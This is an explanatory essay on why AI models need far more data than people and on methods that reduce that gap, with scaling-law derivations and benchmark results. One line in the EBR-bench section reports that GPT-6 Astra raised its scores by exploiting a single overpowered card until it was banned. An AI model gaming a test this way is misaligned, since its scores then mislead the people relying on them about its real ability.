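Patel's most telling evidence concerns models that have finished pretraining. For each professional skill, such as polishing Word documents or drafting securities filings, AI companies need at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

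### What people already know

In a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that most of these comparisons are unfair because they set a person with years of experience against a network that starts from random numbers. On this view, a teenager learning to drive has already had nearly two decades of pretraining, and the hours behind the wheel are only the final stage of training.

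A video game experiment shows how much prior knowledge can matter. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew it to hide familiar cues, without changing the rules or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

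| What the redrawn game hid | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original game) | 1.8 |
| What each object is | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 |
| What and where the objects are, by adding decoys | 7.7 |
| All of these | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. Many gave up before finishing, so 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

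Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent, but on a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for agents of the time. The agent needed about 4 million actions whether or not the game had familiar pictures. People needed about 3,000 with the pictures and 6,500 without them, so even without them people were about 600 times as efficient as the agent. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, the agent would still have needed over 100 times as many actions as they did.

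Other knowledge may explain some of the remaining difference, since the players still knew that things fall and that games have goals. The agent is also old, and Knoche points to a newer one that beats the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. The human score is still higher than every agent's in the comparison on nine of the 26, mostly games that require patient exploration.

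Pretrained language models have useful prior knowledge too. Knoche notes that a frontier model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. This weakens Patel's point about new skills but doesn't refute it. The model can use what it learned only while the documentation is in its context (the text it is currently working with), and companies still need many experts to teach it a profession.

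Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with a whole fleet's data. But he told Knoche that no existing algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argued, someone would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is still hundreds of times a teenager's practice, and the system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer.

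Evolution might also count as a kind of pretraining, but the genome limits how much information it can pass on. Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so its size is closer to 0.75 gigabytes. Either way, the genome is far too small to hold the parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution supplied something like the settings and goals of the learning process, while the brain forms its detailed connections during a lifetime.

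A small amount of inherited information could still greatly reduce the data a person needs. Innate curiosity, for example, might take up little of the genome yet lead a child to useful experience. Knoche thinks developers could rediscover simple drives like this one. Other drives came from hundreds of millions of years of selection, and developers might need a great deal of computation to find an equivalent.

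### How much data the senses provide

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Knoche estimates from retinal measurements that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the waking hours of the first 12 years. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^14 bits to store and contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits of information once its predictable parts are excluded. By this count, vision alone gives a 12-year-old 4 to 15 times as much data as a frontier model gets from text.

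Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, roughly a thousand times less than a frontier model's training data. Such estimates can differ so much partly because vision is very repetitive. A child who looks around the same room for an hour receives over 40 billion bits but learns little from most of them, and nobody has a good way to count only the useful ones.

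Evidence from blind and deaf people depends less on how one counts data. Patel points out that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which suggests that people don't need huge amounts of sensory data to be smart. Byrnes makes the same argument and adds that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child blind from birth receives at most about a seventh as much information as the text corpus holds, while a sighted child receives 15 times as much as the corpus.

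But Byrnes was recalling that percentage without checking it, and Knoche guesses that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision. If Knoche is right, blindness removes only about half of the data, and the test shows much less. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because a child who grows up among fluent signers may see about as much language as other children hear.

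Who chooses the data may also matter more than how much there is. A blind child decides what to touch and ask about, while a model in pretraining is given text it didn't choose.

### How far model size alone can help

The brain is larger than any current AI model, if each synapse counts as one parameter. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Knoche compares 150 trillion synapses with a rumored 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so size might explain part of the gap, though the scaling law limits how much.

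Suppose a developer has split a compute budget between model size, N, and training data, D, in the way that gives the lowest loss. Compute is proportional to N × D, so making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves compute almost unchanged. At the best split, this small trade must also leave the loss unchanged, or a better split would exist. The trade shrinks the size term by a percent of its value and raises the data term by b percent of its value, so the two changes must cancel:

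a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the error above the floor is

L − E = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller dataset, D′, whose data term makes up the whole error:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the ratio of the two datasets gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With DeepMind's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the ratio is about 8.5. Patel, who makes the same argument, rounds it to 10. The ratio doesn't depend on the constants A, B and E, so the limit is the same for small and large training runs.

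A model with 20 times as many parameters, about the size of the brain by Patel's count, would need 4.5 times less data. Even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less, which would reduce the smallest of the language ratios from 50,000 to about 6,000. No number of parameters would be enough to close the gap, so we don't need to settle how many parameters a synapse is worth.

Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result, and this holds for other fits to DeepMind's data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected errors in the original fit and found exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give a factor of 7.1. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) has exponents of 0.351 and 0.459, which give 6.2. Much smaller exponents would change the result, though. If both were 0.15, the factor would be about 100.

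The true exponents are also hard to estimate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative fits that matched four sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to much larger runs, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Other formulas are also possible, and with the one Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, the same derivation gives a factor of only a little over 2.

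The starting model's ratio of training data to size can matter even more than the exponents. Developers often train a smaller model on extra data because it is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the best split of compute between size and data gives about 20. In a model trained on 2,000, the size term is about 3.4 times the data term, and infinite size would cut the data needed about 200-fold.

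Size may explain much more of the gap in driving than in language, because self-driving software has to run on a computer in the car. Knoche calculates that Tesla's current hardware has room for about 32 billion parameters, over a thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. Patel's figures for frontier language models imply between 2 and about 100 tokens per parameter, which is around the best split, so a factor near 8.5 is reasonable for them.

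The derivation also applies the formula to an enormous model with very little data, where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted only five training runs badly. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that learns from 200 million words has 0.000002 words per synapse.

The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that larger models overfit faster when developers repeat the data. An overfitted model has learned its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text.

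Kim and colleagues ran an experiment close to this thought experiment and happened to use 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a person. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but with much stronger protection against overfitting, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They then averaged over several of these larger models and extrapolated to infinite model size and an infinite number of models. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss. This is again a single-digit factor, though it doesn't directly test the 8.5 because their standard recipe already repeated its data.

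Size has a similar effect when models learn a particular skill. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models learn mathematics from less data, but that the gains shrink beyond 32 billion parameters. So for language at least, making current models bigger would leave most of the gap in place. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That seems right, though some of the difference may come from the kind of data people get rather than how they learn from it.

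### Two forecasts from one gap

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes infers from the brain's design, rather than from word counts, that a far better learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random, and notes that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. People invented farming, science and computers without any further change to that design, so a fairly simple algorithm must be able to do all this.

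Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found a company and build it into a large business with no human help. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to get there, probably in 5 to 25 years, and thinks it might need only one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip), even for training. This guess about hardware is based only in small part on sample efficiency. It is based mainly on how much computation the brain does, which Byrnes treats as an upper bound on what AGI would need in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

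Yarrow Bouchard draws a different lesson in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025). Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and sees no basis for guessing whether it is 30 or 120 years away, because nobody can predict progress in basic science. The paper lists six problems, including data efficiency, continual learning and reliability, on which Bouchard thinks language models have made no progress. One of its examples of poor data efficiency is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18.5 years of play, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Knoche calculates 13,300 years from the details of the training run, which is still far more than a lifetime.

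These forecasts are less opposed than they seem, as Byrnes pointed out to Knoche. Both writers think current methods lack something fundamental. Counting from 2025, Byrnes's range is 2030 to 2050, while Bouchard mainly rules out the years before 2030 or 2035, so AGI in 2040 would fit both. They differ more on how much warning there would be. Byrnes expects at most about 30 person-years of research between the new algorithm's first impressive results and AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

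Knoche rejects both inferences. Knoche attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and expects a few familiar kinds of improvement to close most of the rest. If so, there is no missing idea to delay AGI. But most of these improvements use more computation per example, so Knoche thinks training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU could provide.

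Knoche's argument is persuasive for driving and video games, where prior knowledge and small models make a large difference, but weaker for language. Knoche doesn't estimate how much of the gap in language each factor explains. Accounting for model size still leaves a ratio of thousands, which the breadth of models' knowledge, the senses and evolution would have to explain.

### Whether a better learner is possible, near or cheap

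Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a much more sample-efficient learner is possible, that researchers will find it soon, and that it would be cheap to run.

The brain is strong evidence that a learner can need far less data than current AI, at least if it has something like human senses and an evolved starting point. The size of the advantage is less clear. The remaining gap is a factor of about 100 in the game experiment and 6,000 or more in language, but the game experiment used an old AI agent, and the language models know far more than the people they are compared with.

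The size of the gap is almost no help in predicting when researchers will close it. Children learned to talk from 10 to 30 million words long before anyone built a computer, and neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works after decades of study. Byrnes argued in 2025 that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, and added that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

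Developers also have a growing reason to look for ways to learn more from each page of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute quadruples. When text was plentiful, collecting more of it was usually cheaper.

A learner that needs little data might still need a lot of computation. In the scaling law, the model with 20 times as many parameters saves data but takes 4.4 times as much compute to train, and reaching the full 8.5-fold saving would take infinite compute. Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation suggests an efficient version could eventually run on modest hardware. The first version might be much less efficient and need a large data center.

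AI might also reach some milestones without learning efficiently. A company pays to train a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so Patel and Knoche both expect models that learn inefficiently to do a great deal of office work. Poor sample efficiency matters more in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel thinks software engineering is one of these jobs, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

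## Ways to make AI learn from less data, and what they cost

Most existing ways to make AI learn from less data use extra computation to get more out of each example, and Knoche expects future improvements to do the same. For text, the largest measured reductions in data are around tenfold, much smaller than humans' advantage over AI. These reductions were measured on datasets only about as large as what one person hears and reads while growing up.

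Some of these methods improve learning during training, which has a lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters. Others improve learning within a session, when the parameters stay fixed and the model can use new information only while that information remains in the context or in notes.

### Repeating scarce text

The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. After that, the benefit of more repetition shrinks quickly, and eventually the model overfits.

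To protect against overfitting, Kim and colleagues strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step so that only patterns the data keep reinforcing survive. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. Using 8 to 16 passes over the text, they estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

They got below that limit with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions they averaged. Each model started from different random numbers and read the text in a different order. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text contains many useful clues and each model learns to rely on only some of them. An infinitely large ensemble would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if its members trained for longer with weaker weight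 decay. Longer training makes each member worse on its own but may help the members learn different things.

Their 5.17-fold saving is an estimated limit too, not a measured result. Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that extra compute. When Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

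The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that the research lab Q Labs started in 2026, has produced larger savings. Unlike in the speedrun, competitors have almost unlimited compute. They get the same 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data.

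Three months later, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, matched a similar ensemble with far fewer passes over the text. They trained a single model and saved a copy after every two passes, rather than training each member from scratch. After saving each copy, they sharply raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), which pushed the model away from its current solution so that the next copy would be different. Each copy learned from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. They then used a small sample of unseen text to decide how much each copy should count in the average.

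### What the saving costs

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so we can estimate how much extra compute these methods use to save data. We assume that the standard model has the same 1.8 billion parameters as each Slowrun model and reads its larger dataset once. Mandal and colleagues' comparison ensemble had eight models, each making 32 passes. Together they processed 25.6 billion tokens to match a model that reads 1 billion, so they used about 26 times as much compute. In q0, running the previous copy as a teacher adds roughly a third to the compute for each pass. We calculated the last column of the table this way, and the other figures come from Mandal and colleagues.

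| Method | Total passes | Saving in data | Compute relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | about 10-fold | about 26 times |
| q0 | 56 | about 10-fold | about 7 times |
| q0 | 256 | about 12-fold | about 28 times |
| q0 | 960 | about 12.9-fold | about 100 times |

If the standard model were smaller, all four ratios would be higher.

Within months, a better method cut the compute needed for a tenfold data saving by more than two thirds. But with the method fixed, extra compute soon adds very little. Going from 256 passes to 960 almost quadruples the compute and raises the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. The savings look a little better on three easy benchmarks, where the longest run matched the average score of a standard model trained on 16 times as much text.

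Even the method that needs the least compute uses seven times as much to reach the same loss, which lowers software efficiency. It is worth using only when a developer can't get more fresh text, or when that text costs more than the extra compute.

Copying the recipe at frontier scale would also take far too much compute. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens is 100,000 times the size of the Slowrun's. If the models grew by the same factor to keep the ratio of parameters to tokens constant, the compute for eight models would rise 10-billion-fold, from 2.8 × 10^20 operations to 2.8 × 10^30. That is about 3,000 times what Our World in Data estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Developers could use much smaller models relative to their data, but it is unclear how much of the data saving would remain. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings would persist with more text, but this prediction also assumes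 the limit of infinite compute.

Specialized subjects are more promising, because their datasets are small enough to make this practical. Kim and colleagues continued training a finished model on web pages about mathematics. An ensemble that made repeated passes over 4 billion tokens outperformed the usual method with 73 billion, which they calculated as a 17.5-fold saving in data. This might help with the professional skills that Patel says are expensive to teach. But companies teach many of those skills with reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments tested.

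### Synthetic text and artificial patterns

A developer who runs out of text can also have a model write more. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* is a way to do this without an outside source of knowledge. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how the words within a document relate to one another, but it mostly ignores how one document relates to another. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) sets out three steps for using those relations:

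1. Search the training data for pairs of related documents, such as a paper about the Transformer and the code that implements it.
2. Train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. Run this model over the whole dataset and add what it writes to the training text.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) reports that the method improved a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to a trillion tokens, compared with ordinary training at equal compute, and that the new documents were more varied than paraphrases. A trillion tokens is 10,000 times the Slowrun's dataset, so this result is much more relevant to frontier training than the contest is. It is also some evidence that saving data doesn't always require a longer training run, although a model still has to write the extra text.

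Others have tried data that contains no language. Text teaches facts together with general skills, such as keeping track of something over a long passage, and artificial patterns might teach the skills more efficiently. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how cellular automata develop before it saw any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each hold one of a few symbols, and at every step all the cells change by the same rule, based on their neighbors. The researchers used small random neural networks as the rules, ran many grids and kept the most complex results. To predict how each grid would develop, the model had to work out its hidden rule.

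In models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, training on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modeling by up to 6% and let the models reach the same level up to 1.6 times as fast. Training on the patterns also helped more than training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be remarkable if it held up.

The gain from training on the patterns mostly hasn't held up. Stern and colleagues first reproduced it, finding that the patterns lowered perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by 5.4%. They then changed the spread of the random numbers that initially represent tokens in the model. This helped the model that had skipped the patterns more than the one that had trained on them, and the difference between the two disappeared. Much of the original gain apparently came from a badly chosen spread.

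The patterns still helped somewhat when text was very scarce. Stern and colleagues chose the best starting values for each method and gave a 336-million-parameter model extra training on the patterns. This improved the model when it then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion. When compute was fixed, so that training on patterns left less for text, the patterns never lowered the loss on text. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the compute. The largest of these tests used an 881-million-parameter model and 50 billion tokens.

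The models also forgot the patterns once they began training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve text prediction. Artificial patterns may still have some use, because a larger experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, mentioned by Stern and colleagues, did find gains on benchmarks, though it didn't vary the starting values either.

### Practicing inside a learned model

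An AI agent that learns by trial and error usually needs a huge number of attempts. Many of these can take place in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, instead of in the real environment. Researchers train the world model on some recorded real experience, then let the agent practice on the model's predictions.

Atari games provided the first striking results. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, an agent that uses its world model to look ahead through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The paper reports better-than-human play after two hours of experience, though not in every game. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous movements like those robots make, and reports beating DreamerV3, a widely used general agent, by a large margin in tests with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions.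 Looking ahead takes computation at every move, and the 2021 paper lists speeding up the search as future work.

Minecraft is harder, because players must complete a long series of tasks in a new, randomly generated world each time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds there without human examples, and that it did so within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play. Experienced players find diamonds in about 20 minutes, but that figure leaves out the time they spent learning the game.

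Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. The researchers trained its world model on recordings of play, then let the agent practice inside that model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recorded play, with 100 times less data. The world model had 2 billion parameters, and training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips at a time. We can't calculate the total compute without knowing the training time, but it was clearly far more than a simple imitator would need.

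The hundredfold saving in data is the largest in this group of methods, but not all of it comes from imagined practice. In separate tests, agents that only imitated the recordings did better when they built on what the world model had learned than when they built on Google's language model Gemma 3 or started from scratch. So learning to predict the game helped even before any imagined practice. The saving is measured against VPT, so it also includes several years of other improvements.

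How well this would work outside games depends on how accurate the world model is. An agent that practices on wrong predictions can learn to exploit the errors, and a factory or a hospital is harder to predict than Minecraft. Nobody has shown a comparable saving for office work or scientific research.

### Learning within a session

A model can also learn a new task without changing its parameters, by trying the task and remembering what happened. EBR-bench, a test from Epoch AI, measures this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives, and one play takes an experienced person two to four hours. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten times and can take notes, which help it remember details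 after its context fills up and it has to summarize what came before. Its score is the better of the last two plays.

Epoch measures how much a model learned by comparing that score with the better of two plays in a separate run without practice. Thirteen people also completed the test, and for each one Epoch compared the better of the last two plays with the better of the first two.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that when the board game test came out in July 2026, models did not improve over as many as 30 plays, and an expert human completed 20 objectives. An outside audit that month found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were completing two or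 three more.

The result changed again in late 2026. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over the ten plays. They improved almost as much as the people did.

The comparison may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew their early plays wouldn't count, while models in the run without practice had to do their best from the start. However, Epoch saw no sign that anyone wasted the early plays. If the human figure is too high, the models are even closer to people than they appear.

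This result matters for sample efficiency because people and models get the same amount of practice and both start with a great deal of general knowledge, so it avoids much of what Knoche finds unfair in the usual comparisons. On at least one unfamiliar task, models now gain nearly as much as people from a little experience. But this is a single game, and it is played in text, which suits language models. Models may also fall further behind people after ten plays. Epoch stopped running 18-play tests in September, before the newest models came out, because the extra plays had little effect, whereas a person can need dozens of plays to master the game.

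High scores can also have little to do with learning. GPT-6 Astra raised the top scores sharply by exploiting a single powerful card, which Epoch then banned. How much a model improves with practice is more informative here than its final score.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that places AI agents in small unfamiliar games and counts how many actions they need, gave a similar result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It often worked out the rules and wrote them down in its own shorthand, in effect building a world model within a session.

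Within a session, a better way of remembering can save both experience and money. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. The second setup also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, perhaps because the model didn't have to work things out twice.

Progress is steadier on longer tasks. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives agents 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal mathematics, and lets them work on each for at least 12 hours with detailed feedback. Average performance follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale, so further improvements eventually take many more hours. Across successive generations of leading models, learning speed has doubled about every three months.

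### Updating a deployed model

Notes can't store everything a person picks up in years at a job. A developer could instead keep training a deployed model on its experience, which would put the new knowledge into the parameters. The usual obstacle is that new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, as happened to the artificial patterns in the experiments by Stern and colleagues. Mixing old examples in with the new ones can prevent this, but then the developer pays to train on the old ones again.

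The mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues is encouraging because it added a skill to a finished model with far less text than usual. But it still used 4 billion tokens, about 20 times as many words as Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood. To learn a job as an employee does, a model would have to improve from perhaps a few thousand pages and conversations without losing its other abilities. That is different from doing well within a session, and the results on EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 don't show that models are close to doing it.

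### Whether a jump is close

Developers seem to get most of their data savings in training by using more compute. The Slowrun's tenfold saving takes at least several times as much compute as training on fresh text, and Dreamer 4 learns from far fewer recordings by practicing at length inside a large network. Better ideas can reduce the extra compute. Choosing the right weight decay adds almost none to a training step, and q0 achieved the Slowrun's tenfold saving with much less compute. These results don't rule out a method that saves both data and compute, but the largest data savings so far haven't come from one that does both.

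A method that works on 100 million tokens may not work on 10 trillion. For example, the advantage of artificial patterns disappeared with only ten times as much text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining has passed a test at a much larger scale, but the Slowrun methods haven't yet been tested that way.

We also can't multiply the separate savings together. With an equal number of passes, q0 raised the ensemble's saving only from tenfold to twelvefold, and adding artificial patterns to repeated text gave no further benefit when the two had to share the same compute. Even if a 12.9-fold saving carried over to frontier models, it would reduce the smallest language ratio only from 50,000 to about 3,900. That saving already includes much of the benefit of very large models, so we can't simply multiply it by the earlier 8.5-fold limit from model size.

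Learning within a session has advanced much faster. On EBR-bench, models went from no measurable improvement with practice to nearly human improvement in about half a year. EdgeBench results suggest that the underlying ability grew steadily, and the apparent jump may have come when models became good enough at taking notes to benefit from practice. If so, we should expect more sudden-looking gains on individual tests without any new discovery.

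The public evidence points more to useful methods that nobody has combined at scale than to an approaching jump in learning efficiency. This evidence may be out of date, since leading companies rarely publish their training methods and have strong reasons to try these ones. If a company combined them successfully, outsiders might first see an unexplained drop in loss, like the one in the curve for Anthropic's unreleased November model.

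## Whether understanding networks could lead to much better designs

Researchers found most of the existing ways to train on less data by trying variations and keeping whatever lowered the loss. If they understood what happens inside a network, they might be able to find its flaws and fix them directly. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this "intentional design" and describes tracing a problem in a model to its root cause and then making a precise edit. He adds that success isn't guaranteed, because nobody knows how much of a model's behavior interpretability can explain.

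For AI timelines, what matters is whether such a fix makes a model much more capable for the same compute. Getting there takes four steps:

1. Find a mechanism, meaning a part of the network whose computation researchers can describe.
2. Diagnose a defect by showing that the mechanism makes the model worse, or slower to learn, than it has to be.
3. Change the architecture, data or training to remove the defect.
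4. Show that the gain survives in much larger training runs.

Many promising ideas fail at the last step, as artificial patterns did when models got ten times as much text. Researchers also often find an improvement by trial and error and only then look inside the model to learn why it works. When that happens, interpretability explains a gain it didn't cause, so better interpretability wouldn't necessarily produce more gains like it.

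### Cases in which understanding came first

In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what each part of an image-recognition network responds to, and used it to build a state-of-the-art classifier, as Potts (2025) recounts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. They found that the first layer of the leading network of the time had learned very few patterns of medium fineness, and that the second layer contained distortions. The first layer processed the image in large patches, with large steps between them, so Zeiler and Fergus made both smaller. The share of images for which the right label wasn't among the network's five best guesses fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

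Interpretability clearly caused this gain, but the gain soon stopped mattering. By the end of 2014, much deeper networks had cut the same error rate to below 7%.

Language models offer a more recent example. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, circuits in Transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Zeiler and Fergus" once, an induction head helps the model predict "and Fergus" when "Zeiler" appears again. Potts credits this discovery with improving two state space models, H3 and BASED. Like an LSTM, a state space model carries a running memory forward as it processes text, so it needs less computation than a Transformer for long texts.

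H3's designers built small artificial tests of the skill that induction heads provide. Existing state space models did badly on these tests because they struggled to recall earlier tokens and compare them with later ones. H3 added parts that did both. A version with 125 million parameters and two ordinary attention layers had a perplexity 1.0 lower than a Transformer's. Without those layers, H3 was slightly worse than the Transformer.

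Interpretability drove this design. Knowing how Transformers recall text helped researchers fix a defect in a competing architecture and bring it up to about the Transformer's level, which is easier than finding an architecture much better than both.

Potts also mentions registers, which are extra tokens that a Transformer can use as storage. They came from studying Transformers that process images. Researchers noticed that these models were storing general information in a few patches of empty background, which damaged what the models recorded about those patches. Adding registers solved the problem. This helped most with tasks such as locating objects in a picture, so the fix was useful but not comparable to a large saving in compute.

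### Gated attention

Attention sinks are a well-known oddity of language models. In each attention head, one of many units that work in parallel, a token assigns a weight to itself and every earlier token. These weights must add up to 1 even when none of those tokens is relevant, and in that case most of the weight usually goes to the first token in the text, the "sink". Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that an average of 46.7% of all attention went to the first token in an ordinary model.

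The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared over 30 variants of attention, most of which added a gate at some point in the calculation. A gate is a learned filter:

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Y is the signal passing through the gate, X is the model's representation of a token, and W is a set of learned parameters. The function σ turns each number in XW into a value between 0 and 1, which then multiplies the matching number in Y. The gate worked best just after attention, where it can block information a head has gathered if that information isn't useful for the current token.

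In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, this gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding more attention heads or experts helped much less, even though they added at least as many parameters as the gate did. The gate increased running time by less than 2%.

We can measure the gain against the effect of more training text. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.50 to 7.40 after 400 billion tokens, and from 6.18 to 6.13 after 3.5 trillion. The improvement halved, but extra text also helps less by that stage. Judging by how much the model without the gate improved between the two runs, the gate helped about as much as 10% to 15% more text in both. This estimate is rough because the longer run also used different training settings.

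The gate helped more in a deeper model trained in very large batches, where perplexity fell from 7.36 to 7.10. It also let that model train at a higher learning rate, at which the version without the gate failed completely. So part of the benefit is stability, which makes the gate more valuable to a company doing very large training runs than the drop in perplexity alone would indicate.

The gate passes the fourth step fairly well, and Alibaba later used it in its Qwen3-Next models. But Qiu and colleagues didn't discover it through interpretability. They had taken apart an earlier design that used gates to choose between attention heads, and found that the design still worked when there was nothing to choose between. They then tried gates in many places and afterwards studied the ones that worked best.

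Their results also show that the best-known defect wasn't the main problem:

| Gate in the 15-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 46.7% |
| After attention | 5.76 | 4.8% |
| Earlier, on the values that attention combines | 5.82 | 29.7% |
| After attention, but unable to go below 0.5 | 5.90 | 45.1% |

The last gate left the attention sink almost untouched and still produced nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute much of the gain to the gate making attention more expressive. Ordinary attention applies two linear steps in a row, which together can do no more than a single linear step, and a gate between them lets them do more. Someone trying to remove attention sinks might have found the right gate while being partly wrong about why it worked.

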